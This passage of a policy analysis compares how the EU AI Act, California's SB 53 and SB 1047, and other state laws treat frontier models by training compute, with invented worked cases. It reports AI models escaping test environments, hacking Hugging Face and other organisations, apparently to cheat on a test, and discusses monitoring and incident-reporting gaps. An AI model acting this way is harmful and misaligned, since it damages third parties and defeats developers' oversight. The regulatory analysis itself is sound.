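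The provider's more promising argument is that its model is not among the most advanced. The provider should submit benchmark results, or forecasts if training is unfinished, and the Commission strongly advises adding details of the model's architecture, size, data and training methods. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations has a better chance than one trained with 10^26. This should help companies whose models would have counted as large in 2023 but are now ordinary.

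A provider can also accept that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk, though this will be difficult. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason, because a model with good safeguards still has risks that someone must keep assessing. The guidelines give no example of an argument of this kind that would succeed. The 2023 order likewise did not exempt models for refusing dangerous requests.

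A provider's duties continue while it contests the presumption. If the Commission intends to reject the provider's arguments, it must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

### Designation below the threshold

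The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk whatever its training compute. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, performance on benchmarks, and the number of users. A model with 10,000 registered business users is presumed to have wide reach, a threshold carried over from the Council's 2023 test.

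Annex XIII also covers a model's autonomy and the tools it can use. In its answers on AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as produce text, the European Commission writes that these factors "can be decisive" for designation. A small distilled model that is good at hacking could therefore come under the Act.

The weakness is that a provider below 10^25 operations has no duty to tell the Commission that its model is unusually capable, so the Commission or the panel must find such models themselves. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

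If a provider crosses the threshold without notifying the Commission, the Commission can also designate the model as one with systemic risk. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission can fine the provider for failing to notify.

### Companies that modify another company's model

The Act does not specify when a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider itself. Under the guidelines, the company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute.

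A third of the compute used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, is roughly 1.3 × 10^25. Renting the chips for that much compute would cost about $13 million at the rates Clark assumed. The Commission admitted that few modifications were this large in 2025 and described the rule as mainly forward-looking. A company whose modification of a systemic-risk model exceeds the one-third threshold must notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties.

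If a company modifying a model does not know how many operations the original training took and cannot estimate the number, its limit is a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model. Suppose the original model took 10^26 operations. A company that knows this can use up to 3.3 × 10^25 operations on modifications before it becomes a provider. If the original developer keeps the figure secret, a company that cannot estimate it can use only a tenth as many.

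### The duties of Article 55

Article 55 adds four duties to those that apply to providers of ordinary general-purpose models. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (red-teaming). It must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", with any corrective measures, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must also secure the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

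The duty to evaluate goes further than the 2023 order, which required companies to report dangerous-capability tests only if they had run any. The Commission also expects providers to assess risks throughout a model's life, which it counts from the start of the large pre-training run, and to carry out more thorough checks at regular intervals and before important decisions.

"Serious incident" is the least settled term. Under the guidelines, it includes serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model or its infrastructure, such as theft of the model's parameters or a model copying itself to outside systems. For other incidents, the guidelines use the Act's definition for AI systems, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. A model that breaks into another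 company's computers but does little damage does not clearly fit any of these categories.

The Act states these duties in a few lines, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns them into procedures. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission and the member states have confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers, and its Safety and Security chapter to those with systemic-risk models. A company that signs this last chapter writes a framework for identifying, measuring and limiting systemic risks, and reports to the AI Office on how it has applied the framework to each model. The chapter also includes specific measures on autonomous behaviour. Signing is voluntary. The Commission monitors signatories mainly by checking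 that they follow the Code, and may reduce fines based on what they have done under it. Companies that do not sign must show compliance in some other way, such as by comparing their measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information. Signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance, which only formal European standards could provide.

### The calendar and the Digital Omnibus

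The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers that had trained a systemic-risk model for later release, or were training or planning one, had two weeks from that date to notify the Commission. For the first year the Commission could classify models but not penalise providers. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, require safety measures, order a model's withdrawal or recall, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

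Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats a provider's later improvements as part of the same model, so a company that keeps updating an old model instead of pre-training a new one appears to keep the later deadline.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, did not change the threshold or the notification procedure. The Commission's online text of the Act marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and none are in Articles 51 and 52. The Omnibus mainly delayed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category based on what people use a system for, such as hiring or law enforcement. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content of people without their consent. The high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in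 regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Enforcement against providers of general-purpose models began on the original date.

### Notifications and staff

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Commission's overview of the duties includes an email address for notifications, but not the number received or a list of models. Without these, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the two-week rule is working or whether any provider has contested the presumption. This is a poor result for a duty that has applied since August 2025, especially as a list of names and dates need not reveal anything about how a company trains its models.

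The Commission also depends heavily on what providers choose to tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and want the EU to build the capacity to verify them, including claims about compute. A regulator could in principle check a compute figure easily, but only with enough staff and data.

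The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Scientific Panel adds 60 outside experts, who had only recently held their first meeting, and the Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. A team of 36 can read many risk reports but would struggle to repeat the tests behind them for every large developer.

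### The first information requests

The powers came during a crisis. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Stan reported that they did it to cheat on the test. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

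Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it sent formal questions to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, did not name the companies but said the Commission wanted to know how they prevented people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, where the duty applies to models well below 10^25 operations. Companies must answer formal requests. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

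Incident reporting soon proved to be the weak point. OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face hack to the AI Office, but it did not report an incident in May. According to independent security researchers, its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. It also did not report that its agents had turned a German-language website into an improvised chat forum. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" rather narrowly.

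That reading may be defensible, which is a problem with the law as much as with OpenAI. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face hack was reportable but future incidents may not be. A near miss can reveal as much about a model as a successful attack, but the definition of a reportable incident depends largely on the harm done.

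The Commission's public tone hardened in September, when its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control. He also said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the research exception

dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that by 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. A spokesperson told the news outlet Rapporteur, in an article that Uuk also summarises, that the Commission had asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the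 companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

It is disputed whether the Act covers these incidents. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) asked whether it covers models that escape a test environment, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagree. A company could argue that a model being tested before release is a research model, which Article 3 excludes from the definition of a general-purpose AI model, so none of the duties applied to it yet.

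The Commission has a fairly good answer to the research argument. The Act requires a provider to notify as soon as it knows that a model will cross the threshold, which would make little sense if the law did not cover models before release. Under the recitals, providers should also manage risks throughout a model's life, which begins at pre-training according to the guidelines. The research argument is weaker still if the model was already on the EU market and its provider was only testing it again. The hardest case for the Commission is an unreleased model that causes harm in a laboratory outside the EU. The Commission would then rely heavily on its own non-binding guidelines, and only the Court of Justice could settle the matter.

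Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or slip to January (described in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Its sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

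## What must developers above 10^26 operations do under California's SB 53?

Developers above 10^26 operations must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about certain serious accidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers do not have to tell the state that a training run has passed 10^26 operations.

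### SB 1047 and its double test

The California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) at the end of August 2024. The bill would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices.

At the rental prices Clark assumed in 2024, 10^26 operations cost about $104 million, so the two tests nearly coincided. If the price had halved, $100 million would have bought nearly 2 × 10^26 operations, and a new model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 would have escaped the bill. The bill also raised the $100 million each year with inflation. The cost test would therefore have raised the effective compute threshold as computation got cheaper, without a further vote. That makes sense if the aim is to spare small companies, but not if 10^26 operations is supposed to mark a level of danger.

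The bill would have applied to a company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft, write a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy, and be able to shut down the training run and every copy of the model it controlled. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If the risk of such harm was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model or use it for much beyond training and testing.

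The bill would have required developers to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours and, from 2026, to undergo an outside audit every year. Companies running very large computing clusters, which the bill defined by the same speed threshold as the 2023 federal order, would have had to identify customers renting enough computation to train a covered model.

The main fines also depended on compute. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could bring a fine of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computation used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a training run costing $104 million, the maximum fines would be about $10 million for a first violation and $31 million for a repeat.

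### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) described the central question as whether to regulate according to the cost and number of computations or according to a system's actual risks. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to large models even for basic tasks, regardless of where people used them, whether they relied on them for critical decisions or whether they gave them sensitive data.

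Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should act before a catastrophe, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if it was based on evidence.

He is right that small models can be dangerous, as the drug-discovery tool that produced candidate nerve agents showed. But as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued on his blog, thezvi, that is a reason to cover some small models as well as large ones, and the veto left both uncovered. Mowshowitz added that a bill with a lower threshold would have been more likely to be vetoed.

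Later events support Mowshowitz. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but has no cost test, so it relies more heavily on the operation count than SB 1047 did. The legislators conceded the objection in the law's findings, acknowledging that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The real change was that SB 53 requires much less of developers above the threshold. There is a respectable case for that change, since Heim and Koessler had argued that a crude measure should carry light consequences.

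### Whose operations count

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts integer and floating-point operations towards the 10^26. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, much as it would under the FRONTIER Act.

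A company that modifies another developer's model apparently becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 only if it uses, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations of its own. The act defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and who "has used, or intends to use" the required computation. A start-up that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it with 10^24 operations does not seem to qualify, since it did not perform the original training. SB 1047 would have set the threshold for such companies at 3 × 10^25 operations, and the EU sets it at a third of the original model's compute.

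The statute does not address the cases that the European guidelines cover individually, such as synthetic training data and discarded experiments. A developer near the threshold has to decide for itself whether to count the compute used for them.

### Two tiers

Every frontier developer has some duties, and large frontier developers have more. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

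| Subject | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Report with each new or substantially modified model | Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions, website and a way to make contact | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | The same |
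| Public statements | Nothing materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk | The same, and nothing false or misleading about following its own framework |
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| Risk from internal use | No duty | Confidential summaries to the state, normally every three months |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against staff who work on serious risks | The same, plus an anonymous channel inside the company |
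| Fines | The penalty clause does not apply | Up to $1 million per violation |

Revenue alone does not bring a company under the act, so a bank with $50 billion in revenue and no frontier model has no obligations under it. An explainer from the think tank Brookings suggests otherwise by listing companies with more than $500 million in revenue as a category "in addition to" frontier models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) correctly explains that most of the requirements apply only to companies that meet both the compute and revenue thresholds.

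To meet opponents' objections, SB 53's sponsors raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, according to a California Assembly committee analysis (2025). They also removed the requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030.

### The report at release

The lower tier's transparency report requires little information. A start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations must publish which languages the model handles, but does not have to disclose whether it can help someone build a weapon or how many operations were used to train it. Most of the required facts would appear on an ordinary product page, and the act lets developers include them in a longer document such as a system card, the technical report that companies usually publish with a new model.

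Large developers must also use the report to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

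The duty applies when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for use. A developer does not yet have to publish anything about a model that it keeps for its own staff or shares with outsiders mainly for testing.

### A framework that binds its author

A large developer's framework must explain how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to decide that a capability is dangerous, the security of unreleased model weights, its use of outside evaluators, and the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight.

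The act does not set any of those thresholds or define an acceptable level of risk. But a company must follow what it has written, and the Attorney General can seek a fine if it does not. This turns voluntary promises into legal duties. It also gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, because a breach is harder to prove.

A large developer may change its framework at any time, but if the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

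### Which accidents developers must report

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state agency that coordinates disaster response, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. That authority does not have to be OES.

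The definition covers four kinds of incident that a developer must report. The first is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, including their theft, that results in death or bodily injury. The second is a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and showed that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

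Three of the four parts of the definition require actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in California and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first part, and probably not under the others. In the EU the same theft would be a serious incident. California's legislators used wider wording in the act's whistleblower chapter, which also counts unauthorised access that damages property.

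### No notice of a training run

SB 53 does not require developers to tell California that a training run has crossed 10^26 operations, or that they plan one that will. The state's reporting page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, covers reports on critical safety incidents and on risks from internal use, but not notices of training.

Suppose a company starts a training run in January, passes the threshold in April and releases the model in November. Section 4.2 of the 2023 order would have required it to report the run to the federal government before or during training. The EU's rules would require it to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it would pass 10^25 operations. In California, a developer in the lower tier would not have to publish or submit anything until November unless a reportable accident occurred.

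A large developer might report something earlier, because it must send California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. But this wording has a similar weakness to the federal order, which required companies to report certain tests only if they had run them. How often a company assesses its internal models depends mostly on its own framework. It may also replace the three-month reporting schedule with another reasonable one if it tells OES in writing.

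OES also cannot easily check the summaries. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that a developer could understate the risks if no outsider can verify its account, but argues that the incentive to mislead is weak because the published framework gives regulators a written record they can later use against the developer. That argument holds only if someone eventually finds out what happened inside the company.

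Reports of violations are most likely to come from employees. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can sue over retaliation and recover legal fees, even from a developer in the lower tier. SB 1047 would have protected all employees and contractors. An engineer who only keeps the computing cluster running may know better than anyone how large a training run is, but probably does not qualify for SB 53's special protection. California's general whistleblower law still applies to that engineer.

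### Penalties

Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties under the act, which depend on severity and are capped at $1 million per violation. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the cap is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, it is 0.002 per cent, whereas the EU's cap of 3 per cent of turnover would be $1.5 billion.

The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A smaller developer that fails to publish a transparency report or conceals an accident breaks the law, but the act sets no fine for these violations. Legislators may have wanted to spare start-ups, though a company able to spend roughly $100 million on a training run could surely afford a fine.

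### The first year of frameworks

Most of the big companies already had a safety framework when the law took effect, because they had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to write one. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every public version of the frameworks of the twelve developers that had published one. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver had each issued at least two versions. Having a framework does not show that a company has passed 10^26 operations, since the Seoul promises did not depend on California's threshold.

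Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework commits the company to justifying material changes within 30 days, in almost the same words as SB 53. Its changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic has removed the first three texts from the website that hosted them, so readers cannot check the changes the company reports.

Zhu also traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive framework versions and checked whether companies disclosed each material change in their own accounts of the revisions. Companies failed to disclose 64 per cent of the changes by a strict standard, and 30 per cent by a lenient standard that accepts a vague mention. Three quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies left out 70 per cent of the changes that weakened commitments and 52 per cent of those that strengthened them. xAI published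 no account of its four revisions.

These figures do not measure compliance with SB 53, because the sample includes revisions from before 2026. Deciding which changes are material also takes considerable judgement. An AI system did the first round of coding, and no second person coded the changes independently. But Zhu's legal point does not depend on the exact percentages. California requires a company to justify a modification but not to list what it changed. A company can publish a sincere explanation for rewriting its framework without mentioning a promise it removed, and readers would have to compare two long documents to find the omission.

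### Incidents that the state did not have to hear about

Incident reports are exempt from public records requests (CalMatters, 2025), though OES or the Attorney General may share them with the legislature and the governor. OES must publish anonymised totals every year, starting on 1 January 2027.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The state concluded that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is unsurprising given the act's wording, since no injuries were reported and the damage was far below $1 billion. Only the provision on deception might have applied, and only if the models had deceived OpenAI itself in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

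Wiener told Pho's newspaper, Mission Local, that Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. He has the stronger case on this point. SB 1047 defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one was hurt. The increase could come from, for example, a model acting on its own initiative or a critical failure of technical controls. A breakout followed by a hack of another company fits that definition fairly well, and OpenAI would then have had 72 hours to report it.

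### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed the year before. It was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents, and set stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

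SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computation used to train it so far, so a model halfway through training may not qualify yet, and an accident involving it may not have to be reported. The transparency report is not due until release.

OpenAI's proposal is also narrow. It defined the incidents to monitor as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition fits the Hugging Face hack almost exactly, but it would not cover a model that sabotaged its own developer's research or copied itself to a rented server without breaking into anything. The legislature would also have to add a duty to report what the monitoring found, or the state would not learn of it.

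OpenAI presented its request as part of a wider plan. With no substantial federal law in place, it now supports what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that could later become a national standard (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту*). The gap is real, even though the company had just had an embarrassing accident and so had every reason to be seen asking for regulation.

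### Back towards SB 1047

In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare new AI safety plans, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). That month he also signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. California became the third state with such a system, after Connecticut and Virginia, according to *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) by the law firm WilmerHale. SB 53 still does not require a developer to hire an auditor.

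On 18 November, the agencies recommended that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, instead of letting each company write its own, and require independent testing during training as well as before release. Developers would have to report more kinds of incident and have a verified way to shut a model down. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and could limit the use of AI to design its own successors without human input, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

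SB 1047 included shutdown, outside checks and duties that begin before release, but the emergency power goes beyond that bill. The recommendations do not change what SB 53 requires today. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, defends SB 53 as a "critical first step" meant to produce evidence for later rules. The missed incident served that purpose by showing what the definition left out. But the legislature learned of this gap because OpenAI chose to disclose the hack, and the report recommends that California ensure it is told enough about serious incidents.

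### New York and Illinois

SB 53 has inspired similar laws in two other states. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and also requires confidential quarterly reports on risks from internal use. Amendments in March 2026 removed two features from its definition, bringing it closer to California's.

New York's definition lost its minimum training cost and its coverage of distilled models. Without the minimum cost, the New York threshold no longer rises as computation gets cheaper, as SB 1047's would have done. Dropping distilled models was a real loss, because a small distilled model can get much of its ability from a training run far above the threshold. The original New York definition covered some of these models directly. Now it covers them only if their own training passes 10^26 operations, and SB 53 has no clause on distillation either.

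*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills have failed, while modest ones that follow existing industry practice have become law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, supports the modest approach and calls mandatory transparency the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

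Like SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 calls for published frameworks and incident reports, but it adds outside audits, which California's legislators had cut from SB 53 a year earlier. A company that sells the same model in every state will presumably not commission a separate audit for each, so Californians may still get some of the benefit.

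## How would the three rules treat the same model?

| | 2023 order (revoked) | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^25 floating-point operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Legal role of the number | Trigger for reporting | Rebuttable presumption of systemic risk | Part of the definition of a frontier model |
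| Who must comply | Companies developing such a model, or showing an intent to | Providers that place such a model on the EU market | Anyone who trains such a model, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| What they report | Training plans, security, ownership of the weights, red-team results | Estimated training compute and the method of estimating it; later, serious incidents | Basic facts about each new model; critical safety incidents; for large frontier developers, also a safety framework and risk summaries |
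| To whom | Commerce Department | European Commission | The public and the Office of Emergency Services (OES) |
| When | Before, during and after training | Within two weeks of crossing the threshold or knowing that they will; incidents without undue delay | At release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk; summaries of internal-use risk normally every three months |
| Public? | No | Mostly no, but the Commission must publish a list of models | Model reports and frameworks yes; incident reports and risk summaries no |
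| Maximum penalty | No amount in the order or the proposed rule | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for large frontier developers only |

The five cases below are invented. Unless otherwise noted, each involves an American company that offers its models in California and the EU. All five apply the 2023 order as if it were still in force with its interim thresholds. Where the order is unclear, the rule that the Commerce Department proposed in the Federal Register (2024) is the best guide to how officials meant to apply it.

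### A 6 × 10^25 model from a company with $2 billion in revenue

This model exceeds only the EU's threshold. The company must notify the Commission and meet all the systemic-risk duties, and it can be fined up to $60 million if it doesn't. It could argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but the Commission would take into account that the model's total training compute is six times the threshold.

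Under the 2023 order, the company would not have had to report anything about this model, but it might have had to report its computing cluster. A cluster at the order's reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second, running at 40 per cent of its rated speed, could train the model in about 17 days. A company with 30,000 chips would need about two months and would not have had to report its cluster. The order also applied to companies that showed an intent to develop a larger model, so firm plans for a successor at 2 × 10^26 operations would have triggered the reporting duty.

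In California the company's revenue is irrelevant until it trains a frontier model. SB 53 encourages developers to report accidents involving smaller foundation models but does not require them to. If the company trained the same model with another 5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26. The company would then become a large frontier developer and would have to report such accidents.

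### A 1.2 × 10^26 model from a start-up with $50 million in revenue

All three rules apply to the start-up, but their requirements differ greatly. At the rental prices Clark assumed, the training run would cost about $125 million, so investors must be paying for most of it.

The 2023 order had no exemption for small companies, so the start-up would have had to report its plans, security and test results just as Google would. The Commerce Department expected the proposed rule to affect only "well-resourced technology companies", and certified that it would not significantly burden small businesses. In the industry category the department used, a small business could have up to $47 million in annual revenue. This start-up would not have counted as one, because its revenue was $3 million over the limit.

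The EU's systemic-risk duties are also the same for a start-up as for a large company. The start-up's maximum fine would be €15 million, about a third of its annual revenue, because 3 per cent of that revenue is only $1.5 million and the higher figure applies. The Commission could impose a much smaller fine.

California requires little more of the start-up than a short report at release and reports of critical safety incidents, with no fine for failing to provide them. The $500 million revenue test for heavier duties includes the revenue of affiliates, which AGORA's copy of the act defines by control. If a large cloud company controlled the start-up, the start-up would be a large frontier developer from the beginning, but a minority investment without control would not have this effect. The test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so if the start-up's sales rose to $600 million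 in 2027, the heavier duties would begin in January 2028.

### A 3 × 10^23 model trained on biological sequences

Only the revoked order has a threshold low enough to cover this model. The model's total training compute is three times the order's biological threshold, and training it would cost roughly $300,000 at Clark's prices.

Even so, the company could have argued that it had nothing to report, because that threshold conflicted with the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. A model with 5 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would reach 3 × 10^23 operations, yet it would be far smaller than the definition requires. The threshold probably took precedence, since it would otherwise have covered very few models.

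In the EU, the model exceeds the European Commission's indicative threshold of 10^23 operations for general-purpose models, but to qualify it must also be able to generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission counts computer code as text and does not mention DNA or protein sequences. Even if a string of DNA letters counted as text, the model would still fail the main test, which is whether it can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission therefore could not designate it as posing systemic risk, because its power to designate smaller models covers only general-purpose ones. It might be able to do so if the developer combined the model with a chatbot that could discuss the results and do other work.

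SB 53 does not apply either. The model was trained with less than a three-hundredth of the required compute, and a model that handles only biological sequences is hardly "designed for generality of output", as the act requires of a foundation model. SB 53 includes help with a biological weapon among its catastrophic risks only if a frontier model provides that help.

### A 2 × 10^25 modification of another company's open model

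The original developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes its weights. A second company downloads them and uses another 2 × 10^25 operations to train the model further, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26.

The 2023 order's interim condition covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, no matter who performed them, so the second company would have had to report. Under the proposed rule it probably would not have had to, because companies had to notify the department only of a "training run" above 10^26 operations, and this company's run used a fifth as many.

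The EU's one-third test sets the limit for modifications at 3 × 10^25 operations. The second company used 2 × 10^25, so it does not normally become a provider, even though a new model trained from scratch with the same amount of computation would be at twice the 10^25 threshold. The Commission's reason for using a fraction is that the same modification takes more computation on a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat large and small models unequally.

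There are three ways the European answer could change:

- The original developer might keep its training compute secret. If the second company could not estimate the figure, it would be six times over the fallback limit. With open weights, it would know the number of parameters but might not know the number of training tokens.
- The one-third test is only indicative. The underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A company that used its 2 × 10^25 operations to make the model much better at hacking could not safely rely on the fraction alone.
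- The original developer might have clearly excluded use in the EU. If the second company then built the model into a product for the EU market, the Commission would treat it as the provider, whatever the size of the modification.

Under California's rule, the modified model seems to count as a frontier model, but neither company seems to count as a frontier developer. The threshold is cumulative, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes it, so the model's total of 1.1 × 10^26 operations exceeds it. A company apparently becomes a frontier developer only through computing operations it uses itself, and neither company has used enough.

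A court could read the act more broadly and require the second company to comply. The definition of a frontier developer refers to the technical specifications for a frontier model, which include the original run, and another clause requires the act to be "liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". The narrower reading fits the words better, but it would let two companies share the work of training a frontier model and both avoid the law. SB 1047 would not have covered this case either, because its fine-tuning clause applied only if the original model was covered, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

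### A 2 × 10^26 model that stays inside the company

A company trains this model for its own staff and never offers it to customers. The 2023 order covered this case most clearly, because its duties did not depend on release. The company would have had to report from the planning stage onwards.

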